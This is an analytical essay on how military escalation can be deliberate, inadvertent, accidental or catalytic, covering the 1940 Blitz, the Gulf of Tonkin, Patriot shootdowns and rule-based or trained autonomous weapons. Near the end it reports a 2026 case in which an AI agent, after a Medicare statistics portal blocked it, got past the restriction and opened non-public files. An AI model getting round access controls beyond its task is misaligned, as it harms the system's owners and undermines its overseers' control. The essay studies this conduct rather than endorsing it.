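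A third party can provoke a step in any of the four cells. Retaliation against the wrong country may be deliberate or inadvertent, as in the dam case. If the third party jams a bomber's navigation so that its bombs fall on a neutral country, the bombing is accidental. If the third party frightens a government into sending out ships despite a known danger of collision, any resulting collision is an accepted risk.

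### From a bombing error to the Blitz

The German bombers that hit London on 24 August 1940 had set out to attack an oil terminal, according to World History Encyclopedia's *London Blitz*. HistClo's *World War II air campaign*, a weak source from a hobby website, adds that the bombing violated Hitler's standing order against attacking the city. If so, the bombing was accidental escalation, because the person with authority had forbidden it. It would be an accepted risk if Hitler had considered the chance that crews flying at night would miss their target and hit London.

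An article on HistoryNet disputes that the raid was a mistake, arguing from the diary of Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, that Nazi leaders had planned it well in advance. That would make the first step deliberate. RAND and a paper in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume from a military history congress, treat the bombing as accidental. Evidence that the Nazis intended to bomb British civilians at some point would not refute that view, because it would not show that anyone had ordered this raid.

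The British raid on Berlin the following night was deliberate. Churchill's government meant to bomb the city, and someone in it very likely realised what a first raid on the enemy's capital might mean to the Germans. Sallagar (1969), in *The Road to Total War*, an earlier RAND study of the air war, argues that British leaders wrongly assumed the enemy shared their "tit-for-tat" idea of reprisal. They may therefore have expected a limited reply, but misjudging the German response would not make the raid inadvertent.

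The Blitz was deliberate too. On 7 September the Luftwaffe sent 300 bombers to London, and the attacks continued until the following May. The RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Four* describes Hitler's order as revenge for the raid on Berlin. It also quotes Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, telling his commanders on 3 September that the RAF had fewer than a hundred fighters left and that London must be the next target. Göring seems to have been motivated more by an expectation of victory than by revenge.

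Sallagar gives a third explanation. Hitler had repeatedly postponed his invasion of Britain, doubted that it would work and feared the embarrassment of cancelling it. Destroying London offered him a way out. Sallagar thinks Germany would have attacked the city anyway, and that the raids on Berlin only supplied a "spurious excuse". According to the 2008 RAND study, however, the first Berlin raid contributed to Germany's decision to bomb London.

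The bombing of London was an accident and the other two steps were deliberate, whether or not one led to the next. But the disagreement affects the lesson about restraint. If the Berlin raid helped to cause the Blitz, British restraint after the accident might have spared London for a while, but if Sallagar is right, it would have made little difference.

Where the chain begins also matters. An account that starts on 24 August traces the bombing of cities to a German error. But in May the British Cabinet had already stopped restricting its bombers to military objectives in the narrowest sense. In July, according to the congress paper, Churchill was convinced that only a devastating air attack would bring Germany to its knees. An analyst who classifies each step separately still has to decide which step to put first.

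### Retaliating for an attack that never happened

The American air strikes that followed the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964 were deliberate escalation, although they answered an attack that never took place. North Vietnamese patrol boats had attacked the destroyer USS Maddox on 2 August, which gave the American government a real grievance. Two days later, the crews of the Maddox and a second destroyer mistakenly believed they were under attack. No third party had deceived President Johnson. After the strikes, Congress passed a resolution authorising him to use force to defend South Vietnam.

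*Preventing the (Un)thinkable* (Sanders, Sweijs and van Hooft, 2022), a study of how the war in Ukraine might spread to NATO, defines accidental escalation to include cases in which leaders base their decisions on faulty information, so it would count the Tonkin strikes as accidental. This classification has some merit, because the false report helped cause the strikes and a more careful check of the evidence might have prevented them. A warning from Hanoi about the consequences of bombing would not have corrected the report.

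The trouble is that faulty information lies behind a great many decisions that nobody would call accidents. Bethmann-Hollweg misunderstood his army's mobilisation plan, and American leaders in 1950 misjudged China. If every such error made the resulting step accidental, the category would absorb most inadvertent escalation and a good deal of deliberate escalation as well. It is better to call the Tonkin strikes deliberate and to record separately that they rested partly on a false report. ("Partly" because the attack of 2 August was real.)

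The false report still matters because it undermined the strikes as a deterrent. A government deters an enemy by making punishment depend on what the enemy does. North Vietnam did not attack on 4 August and suffered air strikes anyway, which gave it no reason to think that holding back would keep it safe.

### Ideal types

RAND calls its three mechanisms "ideal types", meaning simplified pure cases that real events resemble to different degrees. One event can combine features of several. In RAND's example, a government deliberately escalates because of a false report that the enemy has attacked, which resembles accidental escalation in some ways.

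Many cases seem to mix types only because the analyst has put several things under one label. The events of 1940, for example, look like a mixture of accident and design only if the analyst classifies the whole chain at once instead of each step separately. A single act can also cross two thresholds, one that the decision-maker recognised and one that he did not.

The British Cabinet's decision to loosen its limits on bombing in May 1940 may fit two of the types. Germany was winning on the western front and had just bombed Rotterdam. The new instructions allowed British bombers to attack targets "as closely related as possible" to purely military establishments. The ministers knew they were relaxing a limit, but Sallagar thinks they did not realise how grave the step was and believed they could stop the escalation whenever they chose. If the Germans saw only the change the ministers had in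 mind, the decision was deliberate. If they also saw it as the start of a war against cities, it was inadvertent with respect to that larger threshold.

A group's decision can look mixed because some ministers may have foreseen that it would cross a threshold while others gave this no thought. The sensible test is whether those who approved the order had weighed the possibility beforehand. A junior minister's unspoken worry would not count, since nobody else could have taken it into account.

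Some cases fit more than one category. After May 1940, British bombers found it increasingly difficult to hit small targets and gradually began bombing towns at night because the towns were thought to contain military objectives. Sallagar concludes that the wider escalation was "not willed so much as it was allowed to happen". In 1942 the Cabinet formally made German civilian morale the main aim of the bombing, in effect approving what the crews were already doing.

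It is hard to find a single step in this story to classify. Early on, if ministers knew that bombs meant for a factory might hit houses, they were accepting a risk. Once they knew that the bombs regularly hit houses and left the orders unchanged, continuing the raids was closer to deliberate escalation than to accepting a risk, though the change can't be dated to a particular night. The 1942 decision was certainly intended, but it may not have been an escalation if people on both sides already believed that the bombers were attacking civilians.

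### A remedy for each mechanism

A threat of punishment deters deliberate escalation only if the enemy believes the government making it can carry it out and is willing to accept the consequences. An enemy that cares much more about the dispute than the government does is hard to convince. RAND considers a strategy of denial somewhat more robust. Missile defences around a city, for example, make an attack on it less likely to succeed and reduce the damage if the enemy attacks anyway. A government can also offer rewards or reassurance to make restraint more bearable for the enemy.

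Preventing inadvertent escalation calls instead for clarifying thresholds. Intelligence officers can study the enemy's thresholds, and planners can check their own operations for effects that might alarm the enemy. Explaining one's own threshold to the enemy is sometimes enough. If the enemy understands the threshold and still wants to cross it, deterrence becomes relevant. A single message can both explain a threshold and deter the enemy from crossing it, as when the United States warned Saddam Hussein not to use chemical weapons in the first Gulf War.

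Militaries can prevent accidents through force management, meaning reliable machinery, training, clear rules of engagement and firm discipline. Subordinates who do not know what their leaders want need better information. Mazarr and colleagues note that avoiding accidental escalation depends less on understanding the enemy than on preventing the accident.

When a leader knowingly accepts the risk of an accident, preventing escalation calls for both safeguards and threats. If he sends a ship on a dangerous mission, the crew needs good training and clear rules, but a threat may also persuade him to call the mission off. The threat has to concern the mission, because he can no longer choose to avoid a collision once it has happened.

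A victim of catalytic escalation mainly needs attribution, which Lin defines as identifying the party that should be held politically responsible. In a computer attack, technical attribution uses clues left in the affected machines. All-source attribution adds intercepted messages, informants and political context, and produces a judgment rather than certain proof. Attribution is hardest when the method is new, the intruder has made no mistakes and nobody has an obvious motive. Lin thinks these difficulties seldom all occur together, so the problem is less hopeless than people often suggest. Attribution also aids deterrence, since a country that expects to be identified has more to fear from setting two others against each other.

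### When the remedies conflict

Some of these remedies make others less effective, so a government cannot just adopt them all. RAND warns that measures to deter deliberate escalation may make accidents more likely. Forces that can retaliate within minutes may discourage an enemy from attacking, but they leave less time to discover that an alarm is false. After the Cold War, American and Russian leaders lowered the alert levels of their nuclear forces and loosened the links between warning systems and weapons. That reduced the danger of an accident, but it would also have slowed the response to a real attack.

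Firm threats can have a similar effect. After a Russian missile strike in western Ukraine in 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that any attack on NATO territory would bring a full-force response from the alliance. The threat may have made Russia less likely to attack a NATO country on purpose and encouraged Russian commanders to aim carefully. But Sanders and colleagues point out that an accidental strike on Poland could set off a rapid spiral of retaliation. Exempting accidents from the threat would reduce this danger, but it would also give Russia a reason to call a deliberate strike an accident.

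Explaining a threshold can prevent inadvertent escalation, but it may also help an enemy who wants to escalate deliberately. If a government announces that it would treat an attack on its satellites as an act of war, the enemy learns what to avoid, but also that the satellites are a weakness. It might then look for ways to interfere with them that fall just short of an attack. A vaguer warning might keep a cautious enemy further away, but a less cautious one might cross the line without noticing. Which warning is better depends on whether the government is more worried that the enemy will misunderstand the threshold or that it will escalate deliberately.

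Reassurance involves a similar problem. One side may limit its exercises and stress that it wants to avoid nuclear war, so that the other does not misread its intentions. According to RAND, this can signal a reluctance to fight at higher levels of violence and so encourage deliberate escalation. The other side may decide that it can safely do anything short of using nuclear weapons. In what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, one side may feel freer to start a smaller conflict if both consider nuclear war too destructive to fight.

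A plan meant as defense can still cross a threshold. A state can protect its cities from bombing by flying fighter patrols over them or by bombing enemy airfields. But if neither side has yet bombed the other's homeland, bombing an airfield there is a serious escalation, even if the planners see it as defensive. RAND therefore argues that denial prevents escalation only when the measures are truly defensive.

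Some of the conflicts occur within a single government. Officers are less likely to act against their leaders' wishes if they know what those wishes are, but commanders have security reasons to tell as few people as possible. A government that has promised swift retaliation also has little time to work out who attacked it. Lin lists the need for a rapid response among the conditions that make mistaken attribution more likely, so a third party's provocation is more likely to work when the victim feels it has to act at once.

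To ease these conflicts, Sanders and colleagues recommend that NATO keep a strong force on its eastern border, explain the force's purpose to Russian leaders, tell them where its aircraft and ships are, and make sure the hotline between Moscow and Washington works. The troops are meant to deter an attack, and the communication to prevent misunderstandings. This seems sensible, but it works only if Russian leaders believe what NATO tells them, and a government that fears an attack has reason to doubt such assurances.

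### What the opponent sees

An opponent has to choose a response without knowing what the decision-maker intended or recognised. When a bomb lands on the wrong target, the side that dropped it knows its forces made a mistake, but according to RAND the enemy typically believes the act was deliberate and escalates in response. Opponents also suspect that inadvertent escalation was deliberate. Sanders and colleagues add that leaders in a tense confrontation readily accept evidence of hostile intent and tend to disregard evidence against it.

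Such suspicion can be rational. If a single missile from A lands in an empty field in B, B's analysts might think an accident is four times as likely as a deliberate attack to produce that result. In a peaceful year, they would also assume that any missile crossing the border was twenty times as likely to be an accident as an attack. Multiplying the two figures gives odds of 80 to 1 in favour of an accident, or about a 1% chance that A attacked deliberately.

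During a crisis, the analysts might start by assuming that a missile was three times as likely to be an attack as an accident. The same evidence from the field would then give odds of only 4 to 3 in favour of an accident, leaving a 43% chance that the launch was deliberate. If they also think a government is twice as likely to apologise after an accident as after an attack it wants to disown, an apology would raise the odds to 8 to 3 and lower the chance of a deliberate attack to 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show how B's leaders could weigh the evidence fairly and still find the danger too great to ignore.

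In August 1940 Britain and Germany were already at war, and the British could hardly have known that Hitler had given an order not to bomb London. Airminded's *Tuesday, 27 August 1940* (2010) quotes an article in that day's Times that called the bombing "indiscriminate" and accused the German aircraft of jettisoning their bombs. A crew that jettisons its bombs may have no particular target in mind, so the article did not necessarily accuse the Germans of singling out London. It still blamed them for carelessness, which a government may also want to punish.

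The article also denied that the raid on Berlin was a "tit-for-tat" reprisal. Public statements like this are poor evidence of what a government believes, because governments and newspapers have reasons to present their own side's attacks as legitimate. Sallagar says the Nazis used the word "reprisal" for inhumane acts they wished to commit anyway. An opponent that calls an accident deliberate may have misunderstood it, or may be looking for an excuse.

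An act that one side considers harmless or calming can still alarm the other. Mazarr and colleagues ask how China would interpret an American decision to move aircraft from vulnerable bases near its coast to safer ones in the central Pacific. China might see the move as preparation for war, or as an effort to make a hasty attack less tempting. Computer espionage is similarly ambiguous. Lin explains that spying on a network and attacking it can require the same access and exploit the same weakness, and that an intruder may later be able to replace a spying program with a destructive one. The victim may treat the intrusion as the start of an attack even if the intruder only wanted to read documents.

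Opponents can also underestimate a deliberate step, as with the muddled signals of Operation Rolling Thunder. When the other side does not understand what it is supposed to respond to, the side that sent the signal may conclude that it has to do something more violent.

An analyst therefore needs to record both what the decision-maker behind each step intended and recognised, and what the opponent believed about this. How to prevent a similar step depends mainly on the first judgment, while the opponent's response depends on the second. If A's missile went astray and B believes that A attacked, A needs to persuade B that the launch was a mistake, and then fix its launch procedures. If B retaliates before it is persuaded, A may see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack while B sees it as a measured reply, and the analyst will need to classify it separately.

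## Steps taken by machines following rules set in advance

Suppose B does retaliate for A's stray missile, but only because its government had years earlier programmed a missile battery to fire at the launch site of anything that lands on B's territory. B's ministers learn about both missiles only after their own has been fired, so an analyst can't explain the retaliation by asking what they were thinking when it happened.

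B's program is a standing instruction, which is an order or program set in advance to act whenever stated conditions are met. Such instructions are much older than computers. A sea mine explodes when a hull touches it, whoever owns the ship, and an army may order its sentries to shoot anyone who crosses a fence at night.

### The argument from delegation

One view is that B's retaliation was as deliberate as if a minister had pressed the button. The argument has three premises:

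1. Someone with authority adopted an instruction to carry out a certain act whenever a certain event occurs.
2. By adopting the instruction, that person decided every case it covers.
3. The event occurred, and the machine carried out the act.

Whoever adopted the instruction therefore decided on this particular act. If they also recognised that the act would or might cross a threshold, they escalated deliberately.

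An order comes before the act it produces, and the delay doesn't change who gave it. A general who tells a garrison at noon to fire on any boat that crosses the river has ordered any shots it fires at midnight, even if he is asleep by then and had no idea which boats would come. It would be odd if he stopped being responsible for the shots because he had replaced the garrison with a gun on a tripwire. If that were so, a government could escape responsibility for almost any attack by automating it.

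RAND's 2008 maxim is that people escalate, not weapons. It supports the same conclusion and is a good reason to look for a person behind every machine. But that person may not have intended the step, as when a weapon malfunctions, so the analyst still has to work out what the person intended and recognised.

### Whether a rule decides every case

The second premise is the weak one, because a rule can cover cases that its author never imagined. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule's drafters were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles. They did not anticipate a child's electric toy car, so they have not settled whether to let it in.

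A sentry with orders to shoot anyone who crosses a fence can stop and consider what the orders are for. If he sees that the person crossing is a lost child, he will probably hold his fire. A gun triggered by a tripwire would shoot the child. The officer who installed the gun caused the shot and may well deserve blame, but he did not decide to shoot children if he never thought of the possibility.

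A defender of the premise could reply that the officer decided to accept any result, because he knew that no rule fits every case and chose a machine that cannot make exceptions. But knowing in general that something may go wrong is not the same as weighing a particular possibility.

A more defensible premise is that someone who adopts an instruction decides the kinds of case he has in mind, even if he does not foresee the particular boat or date. For any other case, the analyst has to ask the usual questions about what he intended and recognised.

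An instruction can also outlast the circumstances its author had in mind. If an automatic gun is set to fire on aircraft over an island, its firing may cross no threshold during a war but a very serious one after an armistice. An official who knows about the armistice and leaves the gun switched on has in effect decided again to let it fire. The same is true of a successor who learns of the instruction and keeps it in force. A successor who has never heard of the instruction did not intend the firing, so the analyst should ask what the last official who knowingly left it in force intended.

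### Kahn's doomsday machine

A government might sometimes automate its response so that nobody could reconsider. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn imagined a device, buried deep underground, whose only function was to destroy all human life. A computer would monitor sensors across the United States and set off the device if they detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the country. An enemy who doubted that an American president would choose to end the world would have no reason to doubt this threat, because the computer would carry it out without the president's decision.

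If the Soviet Union dropped five bombs and the machine went off, the leaders who had built it would have escalated deliberately, because they had this case in mind and knew what the machine would do. They would have hoped never to see it happen, but a leader can escalate deliberately and regret it, as the Germans may have done with their submarines. The escalation would be deliberate even if the leaders might have stopped the machine at the last moment had they been able to, because they gave up that ability on purpose to make the threat more convincing.

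Even the doomsday machine could go off in a case its builders had not considered. If an accident at an American bomber base set off five of the country's own weapons, the program would treat the explosions as an attack. The end of the world would then be an accident if the builders had never thought of this case, but an accepted risk if they had discussed it and gone ahead.

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He used the Doomsday Machine to show that a device could do well on most of these criteria and still be unacceptable. If deterrence failed, the machine would automatically kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene.

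### An uncrewed ship with one rule

Most automatic weapons have more limited purposes. In a hypothetical case, a navy sends an uncrewed ship to patrol a disputed strait. The government has given an admiral authority over the ship's program, and he approves a single rule: if a targeting radar locks on to the ship, the ship fires a missile at the source. A targeting radar follows one object closely enough to guide a weapon to it, so a lock may be the only warning of an attack. Nobody on shore monitors the ship's sensors, and one night the ship fires a missile.

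In the case the admiral expected, an enemy destroyer has locked on and the missile hits it. He wanted the ship to do this, and he knew that hitting a warship in peacetime would cross a threshold, so he escalated deliberately even though he was asleep at the time. He can argue that the destroyer was about to attack, which may justify the strike, but the escalation was still deliberate.

Suppose instead that the two navies have been exchanging fire for weeks, and the admiral thinks one more missile will change nothing. Until now a person has ordered every attack, and the enemy's leaders believe that a new stage of the war begins when a machine kills sailors without an order. The program worked properly and the missile hit the kind of target the admiral wanted. The escalation was inadvertent because he overlooked a threshold, as NATO's planners did with their Tomahawks in Bosnia.

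The ship might also mistake a freighter's navigation radar for a targeting radar and sink the freighter. The computer would still have followed its program exactly, because it acts on whatever the sensors report. The admiral approved the rule, and the code that carries it out, as a way of hitting attackers, so he did not order this shot, even if one accepts the delegation argument. The sinking is accidental escalation, for the same reason as the Vincennes's destruction of an airliner. If a third party transmitted a false signal to make the ship fire, the escalation that follows may also be catalytic.

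A software fault could make the ship fire when its sensors have detected nothing. The delegation argument does not apply to this malfunction because the event named in the instruction never occurred, so any escalation is accidental. Escalation would also be accidental if a technician had changed the rule without permission, since he had no authority to order the shot. In these cases the navy would need to repair the code or restrict access to it, whereas after the loss of the freighter it would need better sensors or a narrower rule.

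The classification of the freighter's sinking changes if engineers had warned the admiral about it. Suppose their tests show one false trigger in every 10,000 encounters with another vessel's radar. That sounds safe, but a flotilla of these ships might have 5,000 encounters in a year. The chance of at least one false trigger is then

1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%. If the admiral saw these figures, understood that sinking a freighter might cross a threshold and sent the flotilla anyway, he accepted the risk. To keep the total below 2%, he would have to bring the ships home after about 200 encounters. If the engineers had the figures but he never saw them or considered the danger, the sinking is an accident, though his navy was probably negligent.

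The formula assumes that each encounter is independent, which is doubtful for a fleet of identical machines. Human crews make different mistakes from one another, but ships with the same sensors and program will tend to misread the same model of radar in the same way. The flotilla might be safe in waters where nobody uses that model, yet sink several freighters within a week in waters where it is common. An admiral who knows only the average cannot tell which of these to expect.

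### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot system, which fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the system had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they were based on missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them.

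The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic request for identification but received no reply from the Tornado, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. They fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. The board found that their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of the weapons Iraq had, and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

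The Tornado case differs somewhat from each of the uncrewed ship's mistakes. The radar seems to have measured the aircraft's path correctly, and the computer applied its criteria as written. But the criteria covered an aircraft that the people who wrote them had not meant to include, much as Hart's rule might cover a toy car. A person still made the final decision, but he had to make it quickly and with the wrong label on his screen.

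On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the Patriot system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, which was enough to fire because the battery was in automatic mode. If so, the officer's order led directly to a launch the officer did not intend.

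The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on the Patriot's performance. Its 2005 summary said that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the enemy made only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. About 60 batteries were in place for 30 days and between them could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure might well occur. For example, an error rate of one in a million would give an 86% chance of at least one error in two million observations.

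Neither shootdown was an escalation, because the aircraft were on the same side as the Patriot batteries and the conflict with Iraq did not enter a new stage. The same errors might have crossed a threshold if the aircraft had belonged to a neutral neighbouring country. Whether that would have been an accident or an accepted risk would depend on what commanders knew about the Patriot's errors when they deployed it.

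### When two rules meet

Automated rules that work as intended on their own can cause rapid escalation when they respond to each other. Suppose two rival countries automate their responses along the same disputed coast. Both systems rank hostile acts on ten levels, from a radar lock at level one to missile strikes on ports at level ten. Each system responds to a hostile act two seconds later with an act one level higher. If an operator on one side locks radar on to a ship by mistake, the other side's system responds at level two after two seconds, the first side's system responds at level three after four, and so on. After 18 seconds, one system launches missiles at the other side's ports, before anyone has read the first alarm.

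The systems followed their rules at every step, and nobody chose the result. According to the delegation argument, each step was nevertheless deliberate. This has some plausibility, because the systems could reach level ten only because somebody had written down what to do after a level-nine attack. The officials who approved that rule presumably considered such an attack and thought strikes on ports were the right response, knowing how serious those strikes were.

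They probably did not consider how a level-nine attack might come about. They would have pictured an enemy government deciding to launch it, but the attack was an automatic response to their own system's previous act. Like the American leaders after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, they knew what their response would be but were wrong about the reason for it. Each step can therefore be deliberate even though the whole chain is inadvertent in Posen's sense, because neither government wanted a war at the start. However, if one government knew that its rival had a similar system and had itself worked out how the two would interact, it accepted the risk of the whole chain.

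Including one person in the exchange would make a large difference. Suppose the side that made the first mistake required an officer to approve each response, and he took ten minutes each time, while the other side remained fully automatic. The two sides would need just over 40 minutes to climb the nine levels, and the officer would have four chances to stop. A less burdensome safeguard would be to require approval only above a certain level, such as level three, for either machine.

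In 2011, the pricing rules of two Amazon sellers drove the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the first seller was setting its price at 0.9983 times the second's, while the second was setting its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made some sense on its own, since the first seller was slightly undercutting a competitor and the second may have been planning to buy the book at the lower price if it got an order. Together, the rules raised the price by about 27% a round. No buyer suffered, and the sellers had days to notice.

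Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) to see how autonomous systems would affect deterrence and escalation. The game was set in a future in which the United States, China and American allies in East Asia used these systems widely. The players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and could change how much their machines did without human approval.

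The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The researchers also concluded that machines are worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. For example, if an enemy ship turns away to show restraint but its radar is still locked on, a program with a fixed rule that checks only for the lock will fire.

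Some players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve. If a player switches on a standing instruction, and the enemy sees the change and regards it as a new stage of the crisis, the player has escalated before any machine fires. The escalation is deliberate if he meant the change as a signal. It also resembles brinkmanship, since he gives up some control to frighten the other side.

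One wargame cannot show how often any of this would happen in a real crisis. The researchers had to assume what future machines could do, and players who know that nobody will die may take risks that a government would avoid. The players themselves came up with using autonomy as a signal, so the game is better evidence that officials might do the same than of how likely a machine is to start a war.

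### Unintended engagements in American policy

The American military's main rules on such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That would include the admiral's ship. The directive's guidelines are meant to reduce failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of American operations. The term also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

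Sinking the freighter would be an unintended engagement whether a false reading or a software fault caused it, and whether or not the admiral knew the error rate. The missile that opened a new stage of the war would not be one, because it hit the kind of target he wanted, and neither would the strikes on ports in the 18-second exchange. A weapon could therefore escalate a conflict inadvertently without ever causing an unintended engagement. The definition is reasonable for a safety rule, since engineers can test whether a weapon hits the wrong ship much more easily than they can test how a foreign government will react when the weapon hits the right one.

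The first version of the directive, from 2012, referred to what "human operators" intended and did not mention commanders, as quoted soon after it appeared by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. If an operator deliberately used an autonomous weapon to attack an outpost against his commander's orders, the attack would not have been an unintended engagement under that wording, because the operator intended it. Under the 2023 wording, it arguably would be. The change gives more weight to the intention of the person with authority, although the phrase "commanders or operators" leaves unclear whose intention counts when the two disagree.

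The Department of Defense's definition of failure lists causes including human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys, false signals and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The department says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. Officials who approve a weapon on this basis, knowing its error rate and what a mistake could lead to, have accepted a risk much as the admiral did.

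The Pentagon normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before operational use. Their approval covers particular missions, environments and kinds of target, and a substantial change in any of these requires a new review. Testing must include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. This could help show how the rules of opposing systems interact, but testers are unlikely to have a copy of the rival's system to run against their own.

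The directive does not apply to mines or to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, where an exchange between two automatic systems might well be fastest. It also exempts some weapons from the senior review if an operator supervises them, including those that defend uncrewed vessels by firing at equipment. The admiral's ship would not qualify for this exemption, because nobody is watching it. It might qualify if he put an officer in front of a screen with a button to stop the missile, but if the ship fires two seconds after a radar lock, the officer is unlikely to stop it in time.

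The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) described the 2023 version as current when the memorandum came out in June. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public.

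American targeting doctrine has already moved further towards automatic action. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a revision approved in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. Under such a system, an officer who has time to understand what a machine is about to do, and lets it happen, has made a decision that an analyst can classify. If the officer doesn't have time, the analyst has to examine the decision to approve the program instead.

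It may be hard to find out what that person knew. In a review published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of them said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". His argument shows that he was willing to accept risk in general, but not that he had weighed any particular kind of mistake. The six officials may have come closer to doing that, depending on which risks their teams found and whom they told.

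Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. An error rate measured in trials can become badly outdated once a weapon meets new radars, new waters or an enemy trying to fool it. If nobody tracks its errors in use, officials may still believe they have accepted a risk of one in 10,000 when the real risk is much higher.

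## Steps taken by machines whose behaviour was learned

When a weapon follows a written rule, the officials who approve it can read the rule to learn when it is meant to fire. The admiral's uncrewed ship, for example, fires when a targeting radar locks onto it, so officials can ask what else it might mistake for a lock, and whether that might lead it to fire on a freighter. Many newer systems contain no such rule, because engineers trained them instead of programming each response.

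### What training changes

A machine's behaviour is learned when it results from training. Training starts with a program that contains a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers show the program examples, or let it act in a simulation and score the results, and an automatic procedure repeatedly changes the values to improve the score. The engineers choose the examples and the scoring, but they do not write the rule that the finished program follows, and they usually cannot work it out by inspecting the values.

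This undercuts the first premise of the delegation argument, because an official who approves a trained system is approving something that behaved well in the cases its engineers tried, not an instruction to do a certain thing in certain conditions. The only cases he has clearly decided are those he read about in the test report or had in mind.

People can argue about whether a toy car is a vehicle because they can read the park's rule. To find out what a trained ship would do about an unusual boat, somebody has to show it one, and even a long series of tests leaves room for doubt. Suppose the ship gets through 1,000 simulated encounters without once firing at the wrong target. Its true error rate could still be about 0.3%, because a ship with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty:

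0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05.

Such a ship would make about three mistakes in 1,000 real encounters. This estimate holds only if the real encounters resemble the simulated ones, and the engineers may not know which similarities matter.

### How a learned step can come about

Suppose the navy replaces the admiral's written rule by training the ship in a simulation, where it gains points for destroying attackers and loses them for hitting anyone else. An enemy destroyer then attacks much as destroyers did in the simulation, and the ship fires. The ship has done what the engineers trained it to do and what the admiral wanted. As with the written rule, any escalation is deliberate if the admiral recognised the threshold being crossed and inadvertent if he did not.

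Training can also produce behaviour that nobody notices until conditions change. Suppose every attacker in the simulation approached with its lights off, so the ship learned to treat any unlit vessel as hostile. This did not lower its score, because only attackers were unlit. The ship then sinks a refugee boat that drifts towards it with a dead battery. If that escalates a conflict, the escalation is accidental, unless the admiral had weighed the possibility that the ship might hit civilians and accepted the risk by sending it out anyway. He need not have guessed that the lights would be the reason, since what matters is whether he foresaw the event and its importance.

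In other cases, the system does its job well but takes steps that nobody ordered. Suppose an admiral orders an autonomous ship to track a particular submarine. In training, the engineers gave the ship points for every minute of contact but did not account for borders in the scoring. When the submarine enters the enemy's territorial waters, the ship follows. Better sensors would not prevent this, because the ship has located the submarine correctly.

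### The Medicare portal

In a similar case in June 2026, an AI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government website. (An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as visiting websites to complete a task.) According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. An agent requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked the request, but the agent got past the restriction and opened non-public files.

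EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the agent's access to the Medicare portal to 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August but did not tell the authorities until 10 September, when it sent a message to a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The government made the breach public on 24 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held aggregated statistics.

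Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that "our models took actions we did not intend". By the company's account, people assigned the models the goal of answering questions but not the means. OpenAI had an obvious interest in calling the actions unintended, as the Indian Air Force did after its stray missile, and the Australian investigation has not finished. The explanation is still plausible, because the company had little to gain from breaking into a portal for medical statistics.

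The breach was not an escalation, since Australia was not in a conflict with OpenAI or the United States. It is still a useful test, because the same thing could happen between governments that are in conflict.

### The agent and an insubordinate patrol

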